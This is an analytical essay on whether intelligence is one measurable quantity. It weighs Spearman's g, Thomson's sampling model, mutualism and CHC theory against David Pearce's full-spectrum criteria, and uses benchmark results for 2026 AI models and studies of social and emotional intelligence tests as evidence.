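# The dimensions of intelligence and how advanced AI should be described and measured

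## The question of whether intelligence is one quantity

Intelligence is a loose name for the abilities with which a person, an animal or a machine learns, reasons and solves problems. Psychologists have measured it in people for more than a century, mostly by giving them a range of mental tests and combining the results into one score, the intelligence quotient (IQ). Similarly, AI developers run a new model through benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and announce that it is smarter than the last one. Both practices encourage people to treat intelligence as one quantity, though psychologists have long argued over whether it is. The philosopher David Pearce thinks that treating it this way is badly wrong and that IQ tests miss most of what intelligence is.

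GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, makes a convenient test case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, describes it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and adds that the model has helped to solve open problems of long standing. The open problems are the better sign that Astra can outdo experts, since a problem stays open only while specialists fail to solve it. (OpenAI is describing its own product, though, and "helped" leaves room for a large human share.)

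The same model does badly at things that most adults do without effort. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why a person has stopped running after a bus. Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 53.6% correctly, while twenty human annotators reached 93.1%.

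The gap looks real, but its size is uncertain. The twenty annotators were not a representative sample of the population, and the team kept a question only if every reviewer agreed on the answer, which raises human scores. The gap is not specific to Astra, since Scale Labs' public leaderboard lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, within the margin of error of Astra's result. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap on 85 items that involve tracing ropes or counting matching shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of the somewhat older models tested scored 10.6%.

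These systems can do most easy tasks, and their weaknesses are mostly in visual perception and consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, and the top five got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

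Now suppose someone wants one score for Astra. The obvious method is a weighted average, with weight *w* on the mathematics test and 1 − *w* on the visual one. Suppose also that an ordinary adult would solve none of the mathematics and would match the annotators on the pictures. Then:

- Astra's score is 98*w* + 53.6(1 − *w*).
- The adult's score is 93.1(1 − *w*).

The two scores are equal when *w*, the weight on mathematics, is about 0.29. Astra ranks as more intelligent if mathematics gets more weight than that, and the adult does if it gets less. The test results don't determine *w*. With equal weights Astra scores 75.8, which describes its performance on either test poorly. The percentages also don't share a unit, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the same caution about its own chart of human and AI results.

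Defenders of single scores respond that they would estimate the weights from the correlations between scores rather than pick them by hand.

### Scalars, correlations, latent variables and profiles

A *scalar* is a single number, such as a temperature. A scalar view of intelligence ranks all minds on one scale.

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Taller people tend to be heavier, so height and weight correlate positively.

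A *latent variable* is a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but infer from the pattern of observed scores. For example, a teacher infers one when judging a pupil's "mathematical ability" from marks in algebra, geometry and statistics.

A *profile* keeps the scores apart, one for each ability, like a school report with a mark per subject. Guo and colleagues give enough detail for a small profile of Astra, in percentages of correct answers:

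| Kind of question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | 97.0 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| Physical and spatial | 94.9 | 53.6 | 41.3 |
| Social | 89.1 | 46.1 | 43.0 |
| Abstract and contextual | 89.2 | 55.6 | 33.6 |

Astra scores lowest on social questions, as do 21 of the 25 models in the study. But people find these questions harder too, so the gap between Astra and people is only slightly wider than on physical questions. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause and attributed 53% to perception, so a model that misses the tension behind a polite smile may not have seen the smile properly.

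### Three questions that people run together

When psychologists say that general intelligence exists, they usually mean that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The evidence is correlations across a sample of people, so it shows that abilities vary together in a group, but it doesn't show how any one person's mind works. The correlations also may not hold for other kinds of creature. For example, arm length and leg length correlate across people, but that relation would be a poor way to predict a kangaroo's arm length from its leg length.

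Whether different species or machines can be ranked on a single scale is a separate question. They can be only if every test gives much the same order, or if everyone agrees on how to weight the tests. The visual benchmark shows that the two questions can have different answers. Across its 25 models, scores on physical and social questions correlate at about 0.8 (calculated from the published results), so the models can be ranked fairly consistently against one another. This evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because they come from only eight vendors and many are closely related. The human annotators don't fit into the same ranking, since they beat every model on the pictures but most of them would presumably score close to zero on Astra's mathematics.

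Even among models, the ranking changes from test to test. On Scale Labs' leaderboards, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 leads a benchmark of crisis support, Astra leads one on computational drug discovery, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads one on paid remote work. Some of these leads are tiny (21.25 against 20.83 for remote work), so individually they are weak evidence against a single ranking.

A single score could order AI systems well in general and still be a poor predictor of how a system will do at a given job, which is what a buyer or regulator mostly cares about. Claude Fable 5 topped most leaderboards for reasoning and coding when Zhang and colleagues tested it, but it solved 3 of their 85 items. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues in economic terms that a model with a high average can still be hard to use productively if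 its reliability varies from task to task and users can't tell where it is weak.

A model may get different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that presents the task to the model and stores its notes. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9% from a different harness.

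An insurer can predict claims from a risk score without believing that riskiness is a single trait in drivers. Similarly, an intelligence score might make useful predictions even if it corresponds to no single thing in the mind and would be meaningless for comparing a person with a crow. Whether a score predicts well, whether it measures one thing, and whether it can compare different species are therefore separate questions, and a yes to any one of them settles less than people tend to assume.

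### Pearce's six criteria

*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) presents the fullest alternative considered here to the scalar view. The essay is about how humans might enhance their minds by rewriting their genes. Pearce regards intelligence as a folk concept that can only be defined by stipulation. He dismisses *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from test scores, as a statistical artefact of culture-bound tests. He argues that if intelligence were an "innate scalar brain force", faster computers might well bring more of it, but that several facets of intelligence do not grow with raw processing power. He also wants a theory of intelligence that is neutral between species and cultures and covers every possible state of consciousness.

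His name for a mind that would meet this standard is full-spectrum superintelligence. The blog Qualia Computing reprints the passage in which he sets out six criteria for it:

1. **Binding.** The mind unites widely distributed processing into whole objects and runs a simulation of the world around it, matched across the senses. Pearce contrasts this with simultanagnosia, a disorder in which a person cannot take in the visual field as a whole.
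2. **A unified self.** There has to be someone, or some equivalent of a person, to whom the intelligence belongs. Otherwise, on his view, there is only a collection of algorithms.
3. **Social perspective-taking.** This includes nested attitudes, such as one person's belief about what another hopes that a third fears.
4. **A sense of what matters.** Pearce's example is the difference between a prodigy of calendar arithmetic and Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture.
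5. **Problem-solving across states of consciousness.** His list of states and capacities runs from dreaming and synaesthesia to psychedelic experience, and introspection appears in it too.
6. **Formal reasoning.** This is the pattern-matching, mathematical and linguistic ability that IQ tests score. Pearce calls it "autistic", which is a caricature of autistic people; he considers it indispensable to science and insufficient on its own.

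Pearce expected growth in computing power to accelerate formal reasoning and called the outlook for everything else on the list "murkier". Astra's performance in mathematics fits that expectation, but its results on social questions fit only loosely because many of the models' failures begin with perception. Pearce also argues that digital computers have no unified experience at all, which would disqualify them on binding and selfhood regardless of their scores.

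Researchers can test three of his ideas (social intelligence, introspection and the use of altered states) with tasks that have checkable answers. They can see whether a person correctly infers what someone else believes, whether her reports about her own thinking match what she then does, or whether she solves a problem in a dream that she could not solve awake.

Binding and the unified self are harder to measure, because Pearce means unity of experience and not just good performance. Whether a model succeeds or fails at counting tangled loops doesn't settle whether it has unified experience. A sense of what matters poses a different difficulty, since Pearce himself describes the question of what matters as "hugely contentious".

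Informal evidence from individual users suggests that advanced models may have trouble telling the important from the trivial. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes a research paper that Anthropic's newest model wrote for him. The design was clever, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every critique with a new analysis and never cut anything. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes Astra's successor as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom.

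Pearce rightly calls his list non-exhaustive and provisional. If every definition of intelligence is stipulative, then so is his, and he concedes that any intelligence test will express the values of whoever designs it. The claim that IQ tests miss "most" of intelligence also requires some way of weighing the parts, since missing five of six criteria does not mean missing five sixths of intelligence.

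*What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* (2011), the abstract of a talk by Pearce, says that IQ tests are "mind-blind" and lack ecological validity, meaning that they do not resemble the conditions in which people use their intelligence. If scores on good social tests duplicated *g* almost exactly, IQ tests would already capture social ability. If the two were unrelated, a defender of IQ could reply that social skill is valuable but is not intelligence, and the dispute would be mostly about what the word "intelligence" means. Pearce's case is strongest if social ability is clearly related to the other abilities that count as intelligence, but IQ tests still fail to measure it.

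*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) identifies some of the same candidates among the abilities that current AI models lack, including metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and the understanding of other minds. It presumes, but does not claim to have shown, that such gaps underlie the models' jagged performance.

### The case for one number

Pearce's opponents base their case on how well one number summarises and predicts test scores, which does not require them to believe in a brain force. Scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively across people, even when the tests were designed to measure quite different things, and one factor summarises a large part of that pattern. For example, someone's score on a vocabulary test helps predict how they will do on a puzzle with no words in it.

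Something similar holds for AI models. The research group Epoch AI uses many benchmarks to estimate a single capability score for each model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, its analyst Lee gives Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 for software engineering, so the overall scores rank the two models in the wrong order for a software team. But Astra's mathematics and software scores are both within four points of its overall score. Even on the visual benchmark, where the gap between models and people is so large, the model with the highest total among the 25 also ranks first or ties for first on every kind of question. Anyone who proposes replacing the single score with several needs to show that the additional scores predict something the single score doesn't.

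## How one general factor is drawn from many test scores

The evidence for a general factor began with a few dozen English schoolchildren. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared children's ranks in their school subjects with how well they could tell apart similar notes, shades and weights. At one boys' school he obtained these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
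|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Boys who ranked high in one subject tended to rank high in the others, and even the weakest correlation, between musical talent and telling notes apart, was 0.40. But the pitch and music figures come from only 22 boys, and by modern methods the 95% confidence interval around that 0.40 runs from about zero to 0.7. The table is weak evidence by itself, but it deserves to be taken seriously because psychologists have kept finding the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold.

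Spearman also realised that unreliable measurement makes correlations look weaker than they are. He corrected for this by dividing each correlation by a figure for how well repeated measurements agreed. At a village school, ratings of the children's intelligence correlated with their scores on sensory tests at 0.38 on average, and the correction raised this to 1.01. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the correction was imprecise. Spearman averaged it with the result of another formula, took the true value to be 1, and concluded that the same thing lay behind both sets of scores. He thought a few minutes of testing with a monochord, an instrument with one string, showed a child's intelligence almost as well as their rank in arithmetic did.

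Spearman concluded that dissimilar kinds of intellectual work correlate because they all involve "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left the nature of this function for later research. The words in brackets allow for several causes, and much of the later argument about *g* is over whether there is one cause or many.

### Calculating the loadings

In a one-factor model, a person's score on each test has two parts. One part comes from the general factor. The other is specific to that test, includes luck and measurement error, and has no relation to the factor or to the specific parts of other tests. If every score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then:

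vocabulary score = *a* × *g* + specific part

In this model, the factor loading *a* is the correlation between a test and *g*. Two tests correlate only because both reflect *g*, so their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose that vocabulary correlates with shape puzzles at 0.72 and with arithmetic at 0.63, and that shape puzzles correlate with arithmetic at 0.56. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for the loadings of vocabulary, shape puzzles and arithmetic gives:

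- *ab* = 0.72
- *ac* = 0.63
- *bc* = 0.56

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the last gives *a*² = 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81. So *a* is 0.9, which makes *b* 0.8 and *c* 0.7.

Defenders of a single score can now take its weights from the data. The best estimate of someone's *g* from these tests gives vocabulary about 57% of the weight, shape puzzles 27% and arithmetic 16%. These weights reflect how well each test measures what the tests have in common. Someone comparing Astra with an ordinary adult would probably want to know how much vocabulary or arithmetic matters, which the weights don't measure.

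The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores (the variation between people) that the factor accounts for. In the example, the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%. Real sets of tests usually give a lower average, about 40% to 50%. In a Scottish sample that took the 11 subtests of a standard adult IQ test, the loadings ranged from 0.83 for vocabulary to 0.48 for a speeded symbol-copying task, and the average share works out at 48%. So *g* is a large source of variation, but about half of the differences between people on a typical subtest come from other sources.

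Checking the one-factor model requires at least four tests, because three loadings can almost always reproduce three correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit. If only one factor is at work, splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlations within each pair should give the same product for all three possible splits. For the four school subjects in Spearman's table, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close for such a small sample.

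The rule failed for larger sets of tests. In the Scottish data, copying patterns with blocks and assembling jigsaws correlate at 0.58, but their loadings on *g* imply only 0.39. Both tasks are spatial, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the other for reasons beyond *g*. Psychologists therefore added "group factors" that cover only some of the tests, and Spearman reluctantly accepted them.

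### The same correlations with no general ability

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general ability. He imagined the mind as a great many small processes, which he called bonds, with each test using a random selection of them.

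Suppose there are 10,000 processes, and that being good at one says nothing about whether a person is good at any other. Vocabulary uses 81% of them, shape puzzles 64% and arithmetic 49%, and the score on each test is the sum of the processes it uses. Then:

- Vocabulary uses 8,100 processes and shape puzzles use 6,400.
- Chance alone gives them about 5,184 in common (81% of 6,400).
- Their correlation is the overlap divided by the square root of 8,100 × 6,400, which is 5,184 ÷ 7,200 = 0.72.

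In general, the correlation is the square root of the product of the two shares. This gives 0.63 for vocabulary and arithmetic and 0.56 for shape puzzles and arithmetic. These are the correlations in the earlier example, so a factor analysis would return the same loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, even though the processes are all independent and none is designed to enter into every test.

Factor analysis summarises correlations without identifying what causes them. Spearman wrote that two people's wealth will rise and fall together if both hold shares in the same stock. The same would happen if they held large, overlapping portfolios of unrelated stocks, so his illustration fits Thomson's model at least as well as his own.

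More test scores of the same kind won't show which model is right. Bartholomew and two colleagues later showed how to fit Thomson's model to real scores in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), and concluded that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. The statistician Cosma Shalizi wonders in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* whether the geometry of the scores might distinguish the two models.

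Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson's model restates Spearman's from a different starting point, and notes that Thomson himself disclaimed it as a description of how the mind physically works. This argument has some merit. In the example, the total of each person's 10,000 processes correlates with vocabulary at 0.9, with shape puzzles at 0.8 and with arithmetic at 0.7, so a person's *g* still corresponds to how good their processes are overall. But in Thomson's model, *g* is not a single thing that makes the test scores go up.

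Purely random sampling also fits some results badly. The tasks of repeating digits forwards and backwards must share many processes, yet they correlate only modestly. Vocabulary tests and shape puzzles look completely different but correlate strongly. A supporter of Thomson can drop the assumption of random sampling, but must then explain why such different tests overlap so much.

### Mutualism and process overlap

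Two more recent theories try to explain the overlap without a general ability. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more explanations, which improves her reasoning, which in turn helps her to work out the meaning of new words. They borrowed an equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

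d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ (summing over every other ability *j*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability nears its limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives.

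Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and *M* is 0.3 in both directions. Someone with a limit of 10 for each will end up at about 14.3 on both. Someone with the same vocabulary limit but a reasoning limit of 12 will end up at about 16.5 for reasoning and 14.9 for vocabulary, so the higher reasoning limit raises both abilities. If the two limits are unrelated across a population and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at about 0.55. Many abilities that all help each other produce a positive manifold and a general factor, even though that factor doesn't correspond to anything present at birth.

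Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, stay closer to Thomson. They think tests sample many processes, but some far more often than others. Almost any hard test requires a person to hold information in mind and ignore distractions, whereas only spatial tests require rotating shapes. In their view, the general factor mostly reflects the widely used "executive" processes.

Kovacs and Conway also think executive processes act as a bottleneck. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of keeping track of the steps. She needs both, so her chance of solving it is 45%. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%. On this view, *g* is an index, like a consumer price index, which summarises many prices but doesn't cause any of them.

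A one-off set of test scores can't easily separate these theories from a causal *g*, but other kinds of evidence might:

- **Growth over time.** Mutualism implies that a child's vocabulary now should predict how much her reasoning improves later, and the reverse. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning*, found this pattern among 785 people aged 14 to 25 whom they tested twice. It's the most direct evidence for mutualism I'd want, though an unmeasured cause such as better schooling could produce it too.
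- **Training.** If abilities help one another, or if executive processes are a bottleneck, then improving one should improve others. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme found that training people's working memory did not improve their scores on intelligence tests. This is awkward for both theories, although people may simply have learned tricks for the training tasks.
- **Differences between strong and weak performers.** A bottleneck should matter most for people whose executive processes are weak, so process overlap theory predicts higher correlations between tests among low scorers. Spearman reported such a pattern himself. A causal *g* doesn't predict it but can accommodate it.

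The theories are also compatible. Shared processes could account for part of the positive manifold, and abilities strengthening each other during childhood could account for another part.

### The hierarchy of abilities

Most psychologists nowadays use neither a lone general factor nor a list of unrelated abilities. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges abilities in levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span or spelling, sit at the bottom. Above them are broad abilities that explain why certain narrow ones go together, and many versions put *g* at the top because the broad abilities correlate too. Some of the broad abilities are:

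| Broad ability | A narrow ability within it | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Induction | Find the rule behind a row of shapes |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Word knowledge | Define a word |
| Visual processing | Visualisation | Say how a folded paper will look when opened |
| Working memory | Memory span | Repeat a string of digits |
| Processing speed | Perceptual speed | Find matching symbols against the clock |

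Some researchers would add emotional intelligence as another broad ability.

The psychologists the theory is named after disagreed about the top level. John Carroll included a general factor, *g*. Raymond Cattell and John Horn rejected it, arguing that different sets of tests give different versions of *g* and that it's hard to write a test that uses only one ability. Statistics can't settle the disagreement, because a model with correlated broad abilities and no *g* can fit as well as one with *g* on top.

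Even people who accept *g* have reasons to look at the broad abilities. Fluid reasoning tends to peak around age 20 and then decline slowly, while knowledge holds steady or increases through adulthood. A single score can stay flat while both change. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with *g* at the top, and adds that specific abilities improve long-range forecasts of people's lives.

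### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Pearce presents CHC theory and the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory as rivals and asks which is right. Gardner argued in 1983 that people have several largely independent intelligences. His list came to include linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic intelligence (recognising and classifying things in nature). He also considered adding existential intelligence. Teachers like the theory much more than psychometricians do.

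In *Beyond g*, Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006) tested Gardner's theory of eight separate intelligences. They gave 200 adults two tests for each intelligence. If the intelligences were independent, scores on tests of different ones should hardly have correlated. Instead, the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on one large general factor. The bodily, musical and intrapersonal tests generally had lower loadings, which they attributed to the role of movement, hearing and personality in those abilities.

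Gardner replied that most of the tests relied on language and logic, so they would correlate for that reason whatever else they measured. He also said that his theory rests mainly on other evidence, such as prodigies and patients who lose one ability after brain damage and keep the rest. The complaint about the tests is fair for some of them. It can't explain the whole positive manifold, though, since simple reaction-time tasks involve almost no language or logic and still correlate with IQ. And selective brain damage shows that abilities use partly separate machinery, which is compatible with their being correlated across healthy people. (A car's brakes and engine can fail separately, and expensive cars still tend to have better versions of both.)

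So the evidence is against Gardner's claim of independence for about five of his eight intelligences. He predicted low loadings for the others, and there the dispute is over whether a good sense of balance is intelligence or a talent. The interpersonal result matters most for Pearce, but two tests are not enough to show how social ability relates to *g*.

### Is *g* an artefact of culture-bound tests?

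Pearce dismisses *g* as a statistical artefact and the tests behind it as culture-bound. I think these two claims should be judged separately, because the evidence for them is very different.

He is right that the method guarantees some general factor once all the correlations are positive, and Thomson's model shows that such a factor needn't be a force in the brain. But the method doesn't guarantee positive correlations, so finding them is a discovery about people, whatever the explanation. Verbal and numerical scores could easily have correlated negatively if time spent on words left people worse at numbers. Thurstone, Guilford and others spent decades designing tests of separate abilities, and the scores still correlated positively.

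The charge that *g* is culture-bound is partly right, but the positive manifold isn't peculiar to Western culture. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (2019), Warne and Burningham reanalysed 97 samples with more than 52,000 people. A single factor emerged clearly in 71 samples, and 23 others produced several factors with one general factor above them. The first factor explained 46% of the variance on average, much as in Western countries. Even so, a given score may not mean the same thing everywhere. Average IQ scores rose substantially in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause, so the level of people's scores clearly depends on schooling and other features of their society.

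*g* is also often a good guide to results outside the tests, which a mere artefact would not be. Deary and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between general ability at 11 and a general factor of exam results at 16. Job performance is harder to predict. For many years the standard estimate of its correlation with cognitive tests was about 0.5, but Sackett and colleagues (2022) put it at 0.31, arguing that earlier researchers had overcorrected their data. A correlation of 0.31 is useful to an employer with many applicants, but it leaves about 90% of the variation in performance unexplained.

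Pearce could reply that exams and job appraisals belong to the same culture as the tests and reward the same narrow skills. This is a good point about the value of the predictions, but Pearce would still be accepting that the tests predict exam results and job appraisals.

Pearce's best argument is that a *g* factor can only summarise the tests that someone has put in. Louis Thurstone, an early critic, argued that *g* is just the average of whatever abilities a particular set of tests requires. Supporters answer that large and varied sets all give nearly the same *g*. In *Just One g* (2004), Johnson and colleagues gave 436 adults three different sets of tests and found that the three general factors correlated almost perfectly. I find this a convincing reply to Thurstone but a less convincing one to Pearce, because all three sets consisted of conventional mental tests. If all of them omit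 the ability to work out what someone else wants, their agreement doesn't show how that ability relates to *g*.

So Pearce is wrong to dismiss *g* as just an artefact. A more defensible claim is that *g* is a real regularity of unknown cause, measured with tests that may leave out important abilities.

### Differences within a population

*g* describes how people differ from one another. If everyone in a country scored 20 points higher on an arithmetic test, every correlation and loading would stay the same, because the gaps between people would not have changed. An ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to *g*, however important it is. Nearly all adults can see that a cup is about to fall off a table, so a test of this would be useless for finding *g* in people, even though failing it would be a serious problem for a robot.

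Even among people, the pattern of correlations depends on the group. Spearman noticed that the correlations between academic subjects were smaller among Columbia University students than among his schoolboys, and fitted his theory less well. He put this down to the university students choosing to work hard at some subjects and neglect others.

This makes *g* a poor tool for ranking species or machines. The encyclopedic entry *general intelligence* distinguishes the concept from *g*, and gives the example that humans can work out how to launch space probes while chimpanzees can't. Because that difference is between species, correlations among human test scores contain no information about it. A general factor within an animal species, or among AI models, would have the same limit.

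The same problem arises when someone gives an AI system a human IQ test. The loadings come from human test scores and may not hold for a system that has learned from most of the text on the internet. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* concludes that excellent performance on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming that an AI system has broad abilities, and that an obvious blunder doesn't by itself rule out outstanding general intelligence.

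## Social intelligence as a tested ability in people and in AI systems

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that people need different intelligences for dealing with ideas, with objects and with one another. He defined the last, social intelligence, as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls". The definition covers two abilities, understanding people and managing them, that may not go together. For example, a novelist can understand people very well but run a committee badly.

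Most of the tests that followed measured understanding, because it is easier to test on paper. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test (1928) asked people to pick the best way out of an awkward situation, remember names and faces, identify the emotion behind a remark and choose the best ending for a joke. In *Social Intelligence*, Weis and Süß (2005) report that the test's scores correlated with verbal intelligence at up to 0.70, but that there was no evidence that they agreed with other measures of social ability. It was therefore unclear what the test measured besides verbal intelligence.

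### Two requirements for a separate ability

Before psychologists accept a new ability, they usually want tests of it to correlate with one another, even when their formats differ. They also want these tests to correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities. The tests can still correlate with IQ, since nearly all mental abilities correlate to some degree.

A shared format can make tests look as though they meet the first requirement when they don't. Suppose that two written tests each load 0.3 on social ability and 0.7 on verbal ability, and that the two abilities are unrelated. Then:

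- The two written tests correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.
- Each correlates with a vocabulary test that loads 0.8 on verbal ability at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- Each correlates with a rated interview that loads 0.6 on social ability, and not at all on verbal ability, at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

A researcher who had only the two written tests would think they agreed rather well, but most of that agreement comes from reading. Weis and Süß therefore recommend measuring several abilities, each with several methods, so that researchers can see the effect of the method.

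The early tests mostly failed when researchers checked them in this way. In 1978 Keating compared three written social tests with three academic ones, and the social tests correlated with each other no more than they did with the academic tests. They were also no better at predicting how socially effective a person's peers thought they were. J. P. Guilford's group switched to photographs and cartoons, and reported little correlation with general ability. But when Riggio and colleagues gave a later version of those tests in 1991, the scores grouped with vocabulary and had almost nothing to do with people's own reports of their social skills. (The second result is weak evidence against the tests, because people with poor social insight are badly placed to notice that they lack it.)

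Researchers had more success when they watched what people did. Ford and Tisak (1983) rated participants in an interview on whether they spoke effectively, responded to the questions and used suitable body language. These ratings, along with reports from the participants and from others, formed a factor separate from academic intelligence. In a 1984 experiment by Frederiksen and colleagues, participants played a doctor interviewing a patient. Their performance had few substantial correlations with scores on academic tests, and some of those were negative.

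A low correlation with IQ is weak evidence that a test measures social intelligence, because a test that measures nothing will have one too. Stricker and Rock (1990) had participants reply aloud to an employee in a video and compared the results with other social measures. The correlations among the social measures ranged from −0.08 to 0.37. Behavioural tests are more promising than written ones, but they show low correlations with IQ more reliably than they correlate with each other.

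### Emotional intelligence as a broad ability

The best evidence for a separate ability is for emotional intelligence, which is narrower than what Thorndike had in mind. When psychologists test it as an ability, they mean skill in perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, gave 688 college students a standard emotional intelligence test alongside tests of established broad abilities, and compared several statistical models of the scores. They concluded that emotional intelligence could be added to CHC theory as a broad ability at the same level as fluid reasoning or visual processing. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, reached much the same conclusion with different tests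 and 830 people.

Emotional intelligence correlates with the other broad abilities at about 0.6 after correction for unreliable measurement. Squaring this gives 36% shared variance, so another broad ability leaves nearly two-thirds of the differences in emotional intelligence unexplained. Pearce's case depends on roughly this result, that emotional intelligence is related to the rest of intelligence without duplicating it.

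The test that MacCann and colleagues used can be scored by counting the most popular answer to each question as correct. Someone who notices an emotion that most people miss would then lose points, so the test may be better at detecting poor emotional judgement than exceptional judgement.

It's also unclear how much tests of social intelligence measure beyond general ability. *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* reports that only emotion regulation had enough reliable variance beyond general ability to justify its own score. Recognising emotions and regulating them both helped predict students' grades and engagement after controlling for fluid reasoning and personality, but in opposite directions, which an overall emotional score would hide.

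Ability tests of emotional intelligence add little to the prediction of academic performance, the outcome for which researchers have measured this gain most. In *Emotional Intelligence Predicts Academic Performance* (2020), a meta-analysis with data from more than 42,000 students, MacCann and others found that these tests explained about 2% of the variation in performance beyond IQ and personality. But grades are an unfair criterion for a social ability, and a fairer one would be how well people negotiate, lead or keep friends.

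### Theory of mind and the Eyes test

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In the classic test, called a false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child then has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. Most four- and five-year-olds can answer correctly, so researchers who study adults use harder materials, such as stories about white lies, films of social gatherings and photographs of eyes.

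Scores on these tasks should correlate if the tasks measure one ability, but they mostly don't. In *Minimal Coherence Among Varied Theory of Mind Measures in Childhood and Adulthood* (2019), Warnell and Redcay gave children and adults several of the tasks and found that the scores were barely related. Some of this could be due to measurement, since correlations shrink when a task is unreliable or when nearly everyone passes it. Following a story about a white lie and reading a face could also be different skills.

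*Language and Theory of Mind* (2007), a meta-analysis of 104 studies by Milligan, Astington and Dack, found a correlation of about 0.43 between children's language ability and their performance on false-belief tasks. A child who can't follow the story in a task may fail it even if she understands other people well.

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test is probably the most widely used test for adults. Each of its 36 photographs shows the area around a person's eyes, and the test-taker chooses one of four words for what that person is thinking or feeling. *Eyes and IQ* (2014), a meta-analysis by Baker and colleagues, reports a correlation of only about 0.24 between scores on the test and IQ. This low correlation would be evidence that social ability is separate from IQ if the test were otherwise sound.

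The photographs in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test came from magazines, and nobody knows what the people in them were feeling. The test's designers chose the answers and kept those that enough judges agreed with. Some of the words are also fairly difficult, such as "aghast", which gives people with large vocabularies an advantage. *A Psychometric Analysis of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (Olderbak et al., 2015) found that the items don't all measure the same thing and that scores depend on vocabulary.

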